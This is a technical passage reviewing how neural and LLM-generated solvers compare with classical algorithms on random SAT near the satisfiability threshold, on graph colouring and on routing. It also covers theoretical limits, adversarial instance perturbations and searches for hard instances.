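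The programs written by language models beat the classical solver on the hard delivery routes, with a gap of 6.52% against 6.74%, and on the easy independent set instances, with 1.30% against 1.51%. Both margins are small compared with the variation between instances. The programs were also erratic. FunSearch, the method that produced the winning delivery program, had a gap of 95% on the second problem in the table, where another method using a language model had 6%. Much stronger models have since replaced o4-mini, so these results probably understate how well language models can now write solvers.

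Learned solvers had trouble with the structure of instances as well as their size. Feng and colleagues also tested solvers on maps from transport, robotics and crane operations, where travelling from A to B can cost more than travelling back. RRNCO, a network designed for such problems, had a gap of 1.42% on maps of 131 cities and 15.46% on maps of 323 to 932, while LKH-3 stayed below 0.1%. In another experiment, they trained two GNNs to find useful junctions for joining given points, one using points on a flat plane and the other using graphs with no such geometry. The first learned quickly, but the second made no progress. On a plane, nearby points are usually the ones that matter, so a network can do well by using only those.

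## Testing near the satisfiability threshold

Some random SAT formulas are far harder than others of the same size, mostly because of their clause density α, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Researchers can raise α in small steps to make formulas harder without making them larger, and see whether a learned solver stops finding solutions before classical solvers do. The same method works for language models, and a later section covers their results near the threshold.

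### The phase transition

To generate a random k-SAT formula with *N* variables and *M* clauses, a program picks *k* different variables for each clause and negates each one with a probability of one half. As the density, *M*/*N*, rises, the share of formulas that have a solution falls from nearly all to almost none. *Where do hard problems really exist?* (Marino, 2023) plots this share against the density, using 10,000 formulas for each point. The curve falls more steeply when the formulas have more variables. For infinitely large formulas it would be a step, and the density at which it drops is the satisfiability threshold. The threshold is 1 for 2-SAT, 4.267 for 3-SAT and 9.931 for 4-SAT. Physicists call a sudden change of this kind a phase transition, and the values for 3-SAT and 4-SAT come from methods they developed for disordered magnets.

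The threshold says little about small formulas. The eight-clause formula worked by hand earlier has a density of only 2.67 and no solution.

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the threshold for 3-SAT. Take any fixed assignment. A random clause is false under it only if all three literals are false, which happens with probability 1/8, so the assignment satisfies the clause with probability 7/8 and all *M* clauses with probability (7/8)ᴹ. There are 2ᴺ assignments, and *M* is α times *N*, so the expected number of solutions is

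2ᴺ × (7/8)ᴹ = [2 × (7/8)ᵅ]ᴺ.

The quantity in square brackets is below 1 when α is greater than ln 2 / ln(8/7), which is about 5.19. Above that density, the expected number of solutions shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. The probability that a formula has at least one solution is at most the expected number of solutions, so almost every large formula above 5.19 is unsatisfiable. The same calculation for 4-SAT, with 15/16 in place of 7/8, gives 10.74.

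The true threshold is lower because the average number of solutions can be large even when almost every formula has none. At a density of 4.5, random formulas with 1,000 variables have about 10⁴⁰ solutions on average, but hardly any of these formulas has a solution. The few satisfiable formulas account for the whole average because a formula with one solution tends to have a huge number of them. Starting from a solution, flipping one variable breaks a clause only if that variable supplies the clause's only true literal. At this density, a variable appears in 13.5 clauses on average and supplies the only true literal in about 1.9 of them. About one variable in seven has no such clause, so it can flip on its own to give another solution, and many of these variables can flip together.

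### Easy, hard and easy again

The time complete solvers need rises and then falls as the density increases. At low density, the variables have so few constraints that most guesses lead to a solution. At high density, a few guesses force a contradiction, so the solver can close each branch early. Near the threshold, a wrong guess may not cause a contradiction until the solver has fixed many more variables, which leaves it with a huge number of long branches to search. Formulas above the threshold are easier than those near it, but Marino notes that proving them unsatisfiable remains difficult, and that the lower limit on the computation required falls only as a power of the density.

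Near the threshold, many variables also become frozen, meaning they have the same value in every best assignment. A wrong guess for a frozen variable rules out all the solutions, and the solver may discover this only much later.

The arrangement of the solutions also makes local search difficult. At low density, the solutions form one connected group, in which small changes lead from any solution to any other. At the clustering transition, this group breaks up into exponentially many clusters, and moving between them requires changing a fixed fraction of the variables. Beyond this point, exponentially many assignments also violate a few clauses but can't be improved by any small change, so a search can get stuck in any of them. At the condensation transition, a much smaller number of clusters comes to hold most of the remaining solutions. The values of distant variables then depend strongly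 on each other, and an algorithm that looks only at each variable's surroundings can't easily account for this.

| Density at which | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| solutions split into clusters | 3.86 | 9.38 |
| a few clusters hold most solutions | 3.86 | 9.547 |
| solutions disappear | 4.267 | 9.931 |

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) uses these values. Published estimates differ slightly, and Skenderi's earlier paper on bottlenecks puts clustering in 3-SAT at 3.927.

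Some algorithms still find solutions beyond clustering and even beyond condensation, but none work above the satisfiability threshold, where almost no large formula has a solution. Each solver has its own algorithmic threshold, the density above which it stops finding solutions to large random formulas. The best classical solvers get quite close to the satisfiability threshold on 3-SAT but stop further below it on 4-SAT. Skenderi and colleagues criticize earlier work on learned solvers for mostly using 3-SAT, where the differences between solvers are small.

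### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark covers 3-SAT at densities from 3 to 5 and 4-SAT at densities from 8 to 10, in steps of 0.1. The networks trained on 168,000 3-SAT formulas and 84,000 4-SAT formulas, each with 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 variables. The main test set contained new formulas of the same sizes, and a second set contained formulas with 512 to 16,384 variables. Every solver had to return an assignment and could not answer "unsatisfiable".

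Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on one-bit verdicts. Skenderi and colleagues instead had the network give each variable a number between 0 and 1, and trained it to make every clause nearly true. For the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*", with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the literals fall short of true by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The product of these is 0.01, so the clause counts as 0.99 true. Skenderi and colleagues also tried training the network to reproduce a solution found by a complete solver. It did much worse, probably because a formula can have many solutions and the network cannot predict which one the solver found.

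Unlike NeuroSAT, the other network, QuerySAT, has the advantage of getting feedback while it solves a formula. At every step it proposes values for the variables, receives a measure of how badly they violate the clauses, and uses this measure to update its state.

The classical solvers include two kinds of local search. Simulated annealing proposes flips of randomly chosen variables, at first accepting many that increase the number of violated clauses and later hardly any. Focused Metropolis search picks a violated clause at random and then one of its variables. It flips the variable if the number of violated clauses does not rise. Otherwise, on 3-SAT, it flips the variable with probability 0.37 for one extra violated clause, 0.37² for two, and so on. The table shows the percentage of solvable formulas that each solver solved.

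| Solver | 3-SAT, up to 256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT, up to 256 | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.48 | 71.09 | 47.52 | 15.31 |
| QuerySAT | 92.38 | 89.56 | 66.57 | 59.98 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75 | 95.28 | 82.61 | 81.32 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98 | 99.76 | 95.15 | 98.60 |

A formula counts as solvable here if at least one of the solvers found a solution, so the count omits any satisfiable formula that none of them solved. Most of the known solutions on the smaller formulas came from focused Metropolis search, in runs ten times longer than those scored in the table. This is partly why its own score is close to 100. But this way of counting can't explain why both networks also score below simulated annealing.

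When NeuroSAT failed on a formula of up to 256 variables, its assignment violated an average of only 0.72% of the clauses in 3-SAT and 0.28% in 4-SAT. These averages include formulas that have no solution, and the classical solvers' averages are similar. In a train schedule, a single violated clause may put two trains on the same track, even if the assignment satisfies over 99% of the clauses.

### Where each solver stops

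To estimate algorithmic thresholds, Skenderi and colleagues plotted each solver's success rate against the density for several sizes of formula. If the curves cross at one density, the solver finds larger formulas easier below it and harder above it, so that density is an estimate of the threshold. If the solver does worse with each increase in size, the curves don't cross, and the data give only an upper limit on the threshold. The next table also shows average running times on formulas with 1,024 variables, at a density of 4.1 for 3-SAT and 9.4 for 4-SAT. Survey propagation is a classical method in which clauses and variables exchange messages. It uses the messages to fix the variables whose values look most certain, simplifies the formula, and starts again.

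| Solver | Threshold, 3-SAT | Threshold, 4-SAT | Seconds, 3-SAT | Seconds, 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 | 14.57 | 24.91 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | 134.43 | 322.53 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 1.82 | 13.04 |
| Survey propagation | 4.2 | 9.7 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1.83 | 3.80 |

QuerySAT has the same estimated threshold as simulated annealing on 3-SAT, but on 4-SAT its threshold is 9.1, compared with 9.5 for simulated annealing. Someone who tested only on 3-SAT would miss this gap and might conclude that learned solvers had nearly caught up.

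NeuroSAT's result on 4-SAT is the most informative in the table because changes in how the solutions are arranged can't explain it. NeuroSAT's threshold is about 8.1 clauses per variable, and solutions form one connected group until 9.38, when they split into clusters. The true threshold may be lower, since the tests began at a density of 8. All three classical solvers continue to find solutions well beyond 8.1. For a formula with 10,000 variables, NeuroSAT stops at about 81,000 clauses, and focused Metropolis search at about 98,000. Skenderi and colleagues say that the networks' decline on harder problems fits the known changes in the arrangement of solutions. That could be true of NeuroSAT on 3-SAT, where its threshold of 3.8 is just below clustering at 3.86.

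The classical algorithms survey propagation and focused Metropolis search both have thresholds above the 4-SAT condensation transition, which is at 9.547. This contradicts the common belief, stated in Skenderi's earlier paper, that solving 4-SAT beyond that transition is almost impossible with existing algorithms.

The classical solvers also have better running times, even though these times exclude training, which took NeuroSAT about 37 minutes per pass through the 3-SAT data. The benchmark lists only a CPU for the SAT runs, so a GPU might have shortened the networks' times. Focused Metropolis search is fast partly because it stops as soon as it finds a solution, often early in its run, whereas simulated annealing usually finds one only near the end.

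### Colouring graphs

The benchmark repeats the comparison on graph colouring, in which a solver must give every node one of *q* colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The average number of neighbours per node, *c*, corresponds to the clause density. With three colours, solutions split into clusters at *c* = 4 and disappear at 4.687. With five colours, these thresholds are 12.837 and 13.669.

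The main network, rPI-GNN, builds on the physics-inspired network of Schuetz and colleagues. It also trains from scratch on every graph, but it uses the output of each training step as part of the input to the next. QuerySAT works only on logical formulas, so Skenderi and colleagues translated the colouring problems into SAT for it. The scores below are for graphs of 512 and 1,024 nodes.

| Solver | Score, 3 colours | Score, 5 colours | Threshold, 3 colours | Threshold, 5 colours |
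|---|---|---|---|---|
| rPI-GNN | 69.94 | 61.48 | at most 4.0 | at most 11.4 |
| QuerySAT | 21.55 | 21.82 | at most 3.48 | at most 10 |
| Simulated annealing | 72.84 | 74.69 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.11 | 97.58 | 4.4 | 13.0 |

With three colours, rPI-GNN comes within three points of simulated annealing. On graphs of 1,024 nodes, rPI-GNN took 61 seconds, simulated annealing 66 seconds, and Focused Metropolis search 0.006 seconds. With five colours, rPI-GNN fails well before clustering, as NeuroSAT does on 4-SAT. On graphs of up to 256 nodes, rPI-GNN scored 92.49 with three colours and 68.68 with five.

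Skenderi and colleagues wrote their own version of QuerySAT because the original code did not work on the translated problems, for reasons they could not find. QuerySAT's poor results may therefore reflect their version or the translation as much as the design of the network.

### How many steps to allow

Skenderi and colleagues tested how many rounds NeuroSAT needs by running it on 3-SAT for 32 rounds, 512 rounds, and two rounds per variable. The last two settings worked equally well at the sizes compared, and the researchers conclude that the number of rounds must grow with the formula to keep performance from declining. All the network results on SAT above use two rounds per variable. Each round also takes longer on a larger formula, so doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the running time.

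Classical solvers also need more steps on larger instances, at least when the instances are hard. Skenderi and colleagues ran focused Metropolis search without a time limit on 5-colouring problems known to have a solution. They counted sweeps, where one sweep is as many attempted changes as the graph has nodes. With 12.5 neighbours per node, the typical number of sweeps levelled off as the graphs grew. It grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, *N*, with 13.0 neighbours, and like *e* to the power 0.931 × *N*⁰·⁴¹⁵ with 13.5. By that formula, a graph of 1,000 nodes needs about 13 million sweeps, and one of 10,000 nodes about 3 × 10¹⁸.

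An algorithmic threshold therefore depends on both the solver and its time allowance, so a comparison is fair only if every solver's allowance grows with graph size in a similar way. The allowances here do, but rPI-GNN may need more time. The number of training steps it took to find a 3-colouring grew as the 0.69th power of the number of nodes at *c* = 3.5, but as the 1.31st power at *c* = 3.86. Its allowance grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, so on large enough graphs it will run out of steps even where solutions are still in one group.

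### Bottlenecks in the graph

Skenderi's bottleneck argument offers a reason why 4-SAT is so much harder for networks than 3-SAT. It uses a measure called curvature, which is strongly negative for an edge when the nodes at its two ends have few other connections between their surroundings, which makes the edge a bottleneck. If a literal appears in *d* clauses and each clause has *k* literals, the curvature of an edge between a literal and a clause is at least

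2/*d* + 2/*k* − 2,

unless the literal appears in no other clause, in which case the curvature is zero. As the density rises, literals appear in more and more clauses and 2/*d* shrinks towards zero. Skenderi proves that in very large formulas the curvature itself then approaches 2/*k* − 2, which is −1.33 for 3-SAT and −1.5 for 4-SAT. An earlier theorem about GNNs says that around sufficiently negative edges, a change at one node has almost no effect on the numbers at distant nodes. This effect is called oversquashing.

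The limit applies as the density goes to infinity, far beyond that of any satisfiable formula. At the satisfiability threshold, the bound averages about −1.02 for 3-SAT and −1.40 for 4-SAT. This fits the networks' greater difficulty with 4-SAT, but it doesn't explain at what density they fail. Between densities of 8 and 10, the average bound for 4-SAT falls only from −1.38 to −1.40, while NeuroSAT goes from solving some large formulas to solving none.

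The other solvers in the benchmark are a bigger problem for this explanation. QuerySAT passes messages over the same graphs and reaches 9.1. Survey propagation reaches 9.7 on almost the same graph, even though it sends only one number along each edge, much less than NeuroSAT's lists can hold. It has the advantage of fixing variables and simplifying the formula as it goes, but its success still shows that the graph's bottlenecks don't prevent a message-passing method from solving these formulas.

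In the main experiment, Skenderi changed the test formulas to make their graphs less negatively curved, without retraining the networks. The procedure repeatedly finds the edge with the most negative curvature and adds a new edge between the neighborhoods of its two ends. NeuroSAT's success rate rose from 69.0% to 82.0% on 3-SAT formulas near the threshold and from 43.6% to 68.6% on 4-SAT. A simpler GNN improved from 51.0% to 62.6% on 3-SAT and from 18.0% to 37.4% on 4-SAT.

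However, adding an edge between a literal and a clause also adds the literal to the clause. For example, "*a* or *b* or *c*" might become "*a* or *b* or *c* or *d*". Every old solution still satisfies the longer clause, and some new assignments do too. The altered formulas are therefore easier for any solver, whatever the shape of their graphs. Skenderi acknowledges that the procedure changes the problem and also mentions deleting edges, although the published algorithm only adds them. Running a classical solver on the same altered formulas would show how much of the gain comes from the formulas being easier to satisfy, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

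Two other pieces of evidence are weak. A score combining curvature and density had a correlation of 0.98 with NeuroSAT's error rate, compared with 0.32 for density alone, but this was across only four sets of formulas. When Skenderi gave the networks the curvature of each edge as an extra input, they did not consistently improve. This doesn't refute the explanation, because nearly all edges in hard formulas have similar curvature, so the extra input adds little information.

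### Formulas that look alike to a network

A GNN might also fail because it can't distinguish two different formulas. Suppose every node starts with the same label, and in each round gets a new label based on its old one and those of its neighbours. If two nodes still have the same label when this process stabilises, a standard GNN must give them the same output. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a small example. One formula requires that *a* equals *c*, that *a* differs from *b*, and that *b* differs from *c*. It is satisfied when *a* and *c* are true and *b* is false. A second formula changes only the last condition, requiring *b* to equal *c*, which makes it unsatisfiable. Written as clauses, both formulas have two literals in every clause and every literal in exactly two clauses. Every literal therefore has the same surroundings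 in both, so a standard GNN can't distinguish the formulas.

They prove that more elaborate networks, which label groups of nodes instead of single ones, have the same problem. For any group size, there is a pair of 3-SAT formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that the network can't tell apart. Fixing a few variables first does not always help. A simple remedy is to start the nodes with random numbers, which breaks the symmetry. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia, 2025) proves that a GNN with random starting values can then approximate the right verdicts on any finite set of formulas as closely as desired. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the network will work on formulas outside the set.

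Random formulas have little of this symmetry. To measure it, Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas, forced all literals with the same label to have the same value, and used a SAT solver to check whether a solution remained. If none does, no standard GNN can output a solution. On random 3-SAT near the threshold, a solution almost always remained after three rounds of labelling, even for formulas with 5,000 variables. The first round labels each literal with the number of clauses it appears in. The second adds nothing, because all clauses have three literals, and the third adds the counts of the literals it shares clauses with. They did not report results for random 4-SAT, but its literals appear in more clauses and their counts vary more. They should therefore be at least as easy to tell apart, so NeuroSAT's failure at 8.1 must have another cause.

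### The overlap gap

Some random problems have an overlap gap, meaning that any two good solutions are either nearly the same or very different. This gap is an obstacle for any method that computes each variable's value from nearby variables and clauses. As one random instance changes into another a few clauses at a time, such a method's answer must also change a little at a time, so at some point it would have to pass through the gap, where no good solutions exist.

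Skenderi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by David Gamarnik, which uses this property to show that GNNs have fundamental limits on random instances if the number of layers stays fixed as the graphs grow. They point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their own networks, because those ran for two rounds per variable, so it can't explain the thresholds in their tables.

The theorem probably doesn't explain poor results with 32 rounds either. At a density of 4.2, a literal appears in about six clauses, each with two other literals, so its messages reach roughly 12 times as many literals with each round. In a formula with 1,024 variables, they reach nearly every literal within about four rounds. Messages would fail to reach distant parts of a formula in 32 rounds only if the formula were astronomically large. If more rounds help at practical sizes, it is probably because the search itself takes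 more steps.

### Starting from a classical method

With these explanations ruled out or in doubt, training itself becomes a likely cause. Even if a network can represent a good algorithm, training from random starting weights may not find it. George and Cantwell (2026), in *Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization*, show this on Max-Cut, the graph-splitting problem in Boettcher's comparison. A simple classical method for Max-Cut is equivalent to a very deep GNN with known weights. When they trained GNNs in the ordinary way, performance improved with depth only up to about 16 layers, where it roughly matched the classical method, and then fell to the level of random guessing in deeper networks. When they started a 256-layer network from the known weights and trained it, it performed considerably better than the classical method.

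They then did the same with min-sum, a stronger classical method in which nodes pass messages to determine which group each should go in. Before training, their network computes exactly what min-sum computes, and training can only add corrections. On graphs of 8,192 nodes with three neighbours each, the results work out at 1.312 cut edges per node for plain min-sum, 1.384 for the trained network and 1.382 for simulated annealing with a similar running time. The improved network of Schuetz and colleagues reached 1.337 on graphs of the same type. The min-sum network also maintained its solution quality on graphs much larger than the 512-node graphs it trained on, unlike most of the routing networks.

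The network also closed most of the gap between min-sum and simulated annealing on harder graphs, which have many short loops. Min-sum assumes there are none, and it cut about 1.43 edges per node, while the trained network cut 1.54 and simulated annealing 1.57. Simulated annealing also did better than the network on the three-neighbour graphs when George and Cantwell let its number of steps grow slightly faster than the number of nodes. Their figures leave out the computation used for training, and they see no compelling reason yet to use GNNs for these tasks.

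This is the best evidence among these results that trained GNNs can match or improve on classical message passing, but it doesn't carry over directly to SAT near the threshold. A cut 1% below the best is still good, but a SAT solution must satisfy every clause. A closer test would start a network from survey propagation and train it on 4-SAT. If the network's threshold rose above 9.7, that would be strong evidence that NeuroSAT fails early because of its training.

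### Random and industrial formulas

The density scale works because random formulas have no structure beyond their density and clause length. Formulas from industry have more structure, and their variables often form communities, groups whose members share many clauses with each other and few with other variables. Peltonen and Wattenhofer note that the classical solvers described earlier, which learn clauses from contradictions, do well on industrial formulas with strong communities, while random formulas suit solvers that examine the consequences of each choice more thoroughly before making it.

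Density is a poor guide to difficulty when formulas have communities. One set in Skenderi's experiments imitates the community structure of industrial problems. Its average density is 9.73, higher than the 9.08 of the random 4-SAT set, yet NeuroSAT failed on 25% of its formulas and 56% of the random ones. A high density in a scheduling formula therefore doesn't mean a network will fail on it.

Networks can also fail on industrial formulas in ways that they do not on random ones. Peltonen and Wattenhofer applied their labelling test to 448 satisfiable formulas from the International SAT Competition, which include problems from scheduling, cryptography and circuit design as well as puzzles built to be hard. A standard GNN could in principle output a solution for only 234 of them. It could not do so for any of the 11 formulas about multiplier circuits or for 23 of the 42 from cryptography. For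 the other 19 cryptographic formulas, a solution took about 16 rounds of labelling on average, compared with three for random 3-SAT. The sample left out files above 10 megabytes, so the results do not cover the largest industrial formulas.

Learned solvers mostly train on random formulas because these are easy to generate. A network may work on a company's formulas even if it fails on random 4-SAT at a density of 8.1. Doing well near the threshold also doesn't guarantee that a network can represent a solution to a circuit problem. Someone who plans to use a learned solver on such problems can run the labelling test on past instances before training, since the test needs only an ordinary SAT solver.

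## Searching for instances on which a solver fails

Random formulas and public benchmarks test a solver on instances chosen without regard to that solver. A harsher test is to search for instances on which that solver fails. If P differs from NP, every fast SAT solver fails on some instances, and a fast program can find them.

### What theory guarantees

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* that if P differs from NP, then for every fast SAT solver there is a fast program that generates formulas on which the solver often errs. For a solver that makes no random choices, the error rate is at least one in six at infinitely many formula lengths. So if P differs from NP, a fast solver can't be considered safe on the grounds that no ordinary process would produce the formulas it gets wrong.

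The proof takes a solver that only returns "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" and uses it in a procedure that searches for a satisfying assignment. The procedure first submits the whole formula. If the solver returns "satisfiable", the procedure sets the first variable to false and then to true, submits both shortened formulas, and continues with one that the solver labels satisfiable. Suppose the solver wrongly labels the eight-clause formula from earlier satisfiable, but labels it unsatisfiable both with *a* false and with *a* true. These three answers contradict each other, because any solution must make *a* either false or true. The procedure has therefore detected that at least one answer is wrong, but it can't identify which.

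The procedure can therefore end in three ways: with an assignment it has checked, a contradiction like this one, or an immediate "unsatisfiable" from the solver.

Gutfreund and colleagues then consider the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length *n* for which the procedure finds no assignment". Given such a formula and a solution to it, a computer could quickly confirm the failure by checking the solution and running the procedure. Any statement whose evidence can be checked quickly can be translated into SAT, so this one becomes a single large formula, *F*. If the procedure fails on some satisfiable formula of length *n*, then *F* is satisfiable.

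The last step is to run the procedure on *F*. If the solver calls *F* unsatisfiable, it is wrong about *F*. If its answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. If the procedure finds an assignment for *F*, that assignment encodes a smaller satisfiable formula on which the procedure fails. Running the procedure on the smaller formula must then produce a wrong "unsatisfiable" or a contradiction. Every case yields at most three formulas, and the solver is wrong about at least one of them.

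For solvers that make random choices, Gutfreund and colleagues proved a lower error rate of 3%. Vereshchagin (2011) raised it to almost one third in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, using a generator that may vary the length of its formulas. Raising the rate further would need a new idea, because the proof shows only that the solver fails on one formula in three.

### What the theorem leaves open

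The theorem gives no failure rate for ordinary use. Its generator runs the solver it is built to defeat, so each solver has a different generator. A company's scheduling formulas come from its orders and machines, not from such a generator. Gutfreund and colleagues also describe a single generator that works against all fast solvers, but it needs slightly more than polynomial time, and the error rate it guarantees may shrink towards zero as the formulas grow.

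The theorem applies not only to neural networks but also to every hand-designed SAT heuristic that runs in polynomial time. It also applies to a complete solver with a polynomial time limit if software reports each timeout as "unsatisfiable".

It is also impractical as a testing method, because *F* has to describe every step of the solver's computation. NeuroSAT updates lists of 128 numbers over 26 rounds, so by a rough count *F* would have billions of clauses even when the formulas under test have only 40 variables.

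Unless SAT is easy, no fast heuristic for it works well on every distribution that a fast program can generate. A solver's good record on instances from one source is evidence of how it will perform on that source, and a buyer whose instances start coming from another source needs new tests.

The procedure also has a practical limitation, since it can output three formulas without showing which one the solver got wrong. Gutfreund and colleagues asked for a "dream-breaker", a program that outputs a formula together with a solution that the solver misses. They note that cryptography provides one if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester picks a random input, computes the output, and writes "find an input that gives this output" as a SAT formula. The tester already knows a solution, and a solver that could always find one would be able to reverse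 the function. Vereshchagin reports that later work constructed dream-breakers without one-way functions, assuming instead that SAT is hard in the worst case.

### Why training data covers an easier problem

Training a network to solve yes-or-no problems usually requires many instances with known answers. Labelling large instances with a complete solver can take too long, so researchers often write a fast generator that produces each instance together with its answer. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that no such generator can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem. The proof assumes that NP differs from coNP, which for SAT means that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability.

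Anyone with a record of a generator's random choices can rerun the generator and confirm that it outputs a given formula with the label "unsatisfiable". The record is therefore short evidence that the formula has no solution. If a fast generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, all of them would have short evidence, which contradicts the assumption. The instances that a generator does produce form an easier problem, in which both answers have short evidence. This problem is no longer NP-hard, but it may still be difficult.

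Yehuda and colleagues showed the practical danger on a database problem, deciding whether the results of one query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and made 99 variants of each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. A network trained on this data was right on 94.2% of new pairs made the same way. Its accuracy dropped when they tested it on all 537,477,120 pairs of one small size, where answering "no" every time would have scored over 90%. Accuracy was lower still on 250,000 larger pairs with about equal numbers of each answer. If they had tested only on pairs from their own generator, they would have concluded that the network had learned the problem.

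Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. An application may need only the easier sub-problem. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that learn without labels, such as the training in Skenderi and colleagues' benchmark, which rewarded a network for making clauses nearly true. However, testing a solver's verdicts still requires known answers, so the same problem arises in testing.

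### Changes that keep the answer known

A tester can create instances with known answers by slightly changing a solved instance, under rules that guarantee the new answer. For example, the seven-clause formula from earlier is satisfied when *a*, *b* and *c* are all true. The tester can change any literal as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that is true under this assignment. In clause 4, "*a* or not *b* or not *c*", the tester can change "not *b*" to "*b*", because *a* still makes the clause true.

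In clause 7, "not *a* or not *b* or *c*", changing "*c*" to "not *c*" is against the rules because *c* was the only true literal. The changed formula still has a solution, with *a* and *b* true and *c* false, but the tester would have to solve it to know that.

Unsatisfiable formulas need different rules. Deleting a literal from a clause makes the clause stricter, and adding a clause adds a requirement, so neither change can create a solution. For example, the eight-clause formula is still unsatisfiable if clause 1 becomes "*a* or *b*".

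Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) attacked learned solvers with changes of this type in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. They chose the changes using gradients, which measure how strongly a network's output responds to each part of its input. Changing about 5% of the literals was enough to make NeuroSAT's verdict wrong on most instances. In the seven-clause formula, that is one of 21 literals. Even without an attack, NeuroSAT missed 27% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, but the attack shows that many of its correct verdicts were fragile too. Training on the altered formulas made the network more robust, but this only shows resistance to the kinds of change used in training.

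Geisler and colleagues also attacked solvers for the travelling salesman problem, where a tester can add a city to a map whose best tour is known. Suppose visiting the new city between two neighbours on that tour adds 2 km, and no other pair of cities gives a shorter detour. Removing the new city from any tour of the larger map leaves a tour of the original map that is at least 2 km shorter. The best tour of the larger map is therefore the original best tour with the 2 km detour.

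These rules generate labelled instances quickly, so by the theorem of Yehuda and colleagues they can't reach every instance. A successful attack still proves that the solver got that instance wrong, because the tester knows the right answer.

### Attacks that need no best answer

For large optimization problems, the tester may not know the best possible result. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROCO, a method that works without it. ROCO changes a problem instance only in ways that cannot make the best possible result worse. If the solver's result then gets worse, the gap between it and the best possible result must have grown.

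In a scheduling problem, for example, an attacker can delete rules of the form "job A must finish before job B starts". Every old schedule remains legal, so a competent solver should never return a longer schedule than before. The attacker doesn't need access to the solver's internals. It makes a change, runs the solver, and uses the result to choose the next change, either by trial and error or with a trained network.

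The table shows how much worse each solver's average result became when the trained network attacked it. The scheduling instances have 50 jobs. The maps have 100 cities, and the distance between two cities can depend on the direction of travel. In the coverage problem, a solver picks a limited number of sets from 100 to maximize the total value of the items they contain.

| Problem | Allowed change | Solver | Result worse by |
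|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Delete an ordering rule | Shortest job first | 1.4% |
| | | Tetris | 14.2% |
| Travelling salesman | Halve a distance | Nearest neighbour | 5.0% |
| | | MatNet (a neural network) | 2.0% |
| | | LKH-3 | 0.6% |
| Coverage | Add an item to a set | Greedy | 1.5% |
| | | CBC | 30.0% |
| | | Gurobi | 1.1% |

MatNet, the only learned solver here, lost more than LKH-3 but less than the simple nearest-neighbour rule. CBC, a classical exact solver given half a second per instance, lost the most. Classical solvers can therefore be fragile under small changes too, so a fair test includes attacks on them as well as on neural networks. Lu and colleagues also report that the commercial solver Gurobi lost over 20% on a different problem, but on this one it lost between 1% and 2% at every size.

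Repeatedly making random changes and keeping the most damaging ones lengthened MatNet's tours about 70% as much as the trained attacker did. MatNet normally trains on a continuous supply of new maps, which made it slightly more robust. Its performance fell by 2.0% under attack, compared with 2.2% for a copy trained on 10,000 fixed maps.

### Hard Instances on Demand

Making small changes to existing instances finds only instances similar to them. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) instead search a whole space of instances from scratch. They target exact solvers, so a hard instance is one that takes a long time to solve.

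The tester first chooses a way to encode an instance as a list of numbers. A SAT instance with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals becomes a list of 3,000 whole numbers, each standing for one literal. An optimizer, a general-purpose program for finding inputs that maximize a measured quantity, generates a list. The testing software turns the list into a formula, runs the solver on it and measures the time taken, which the optimizer uses to generate the next list. The optimizer needs no information about SAT or how the solver works.

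The full workflow has these steps:

1. Choose an instance size at which testing one random instance takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, so that tens of thousands of tests are affordable.
2. Run 20 different optimizers twice each, with 15,000 tests per run.
3. Take the best two or three families of optimizer and run them five times each, with 100,000 tests per run.
4. Measure the hardest instances again on one quiet machine. If the solver makes random choices, use new random seeds, the numbers that determine those choices.

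Fravel and colleagues tried this on four problems, with some variation in the number of runs and tests. One was the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip along a graph's edges can visit every node exactly once. Another was flow-shop scheduling, where every job passes through the same machines in the same order. The times below are in seconds.

| Problem | Hardest random instance | Hardest found by the search | The same, with new seeds |
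|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 200 variables | 0.47 | 12.0 | not applicable |
| Travelling salesman, 20 cities | 0.70 | 13.5 | 7.99 |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 nodes | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs and 5 machines | 4.50 | 238.6 | 235.3 |

The random instances came from pools at least as large as the number of instances tested in one run of the search. For the flow shop, none of the 100,000 random instances took more than 4.5 seconds, but the search found one that took about four minutes.

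The SAT score is the time taken by the fastest of three solvers, so a formula scores high only if it is slow for all three. Fravel and colleagues compared their formulas with 498 of similar size from the SAT Competition. The easier of their two best formulas was harder than 78% of these. All the competition formulas that were at least as hard came from families that experts had designed or built generators for. When the optimizer could also choose the number of clauses, it converged on a density of 4.4, close to the satisfiability threshold. Density explains only part of the difficulty, because a random formula at the threshold took less than a second to solve.

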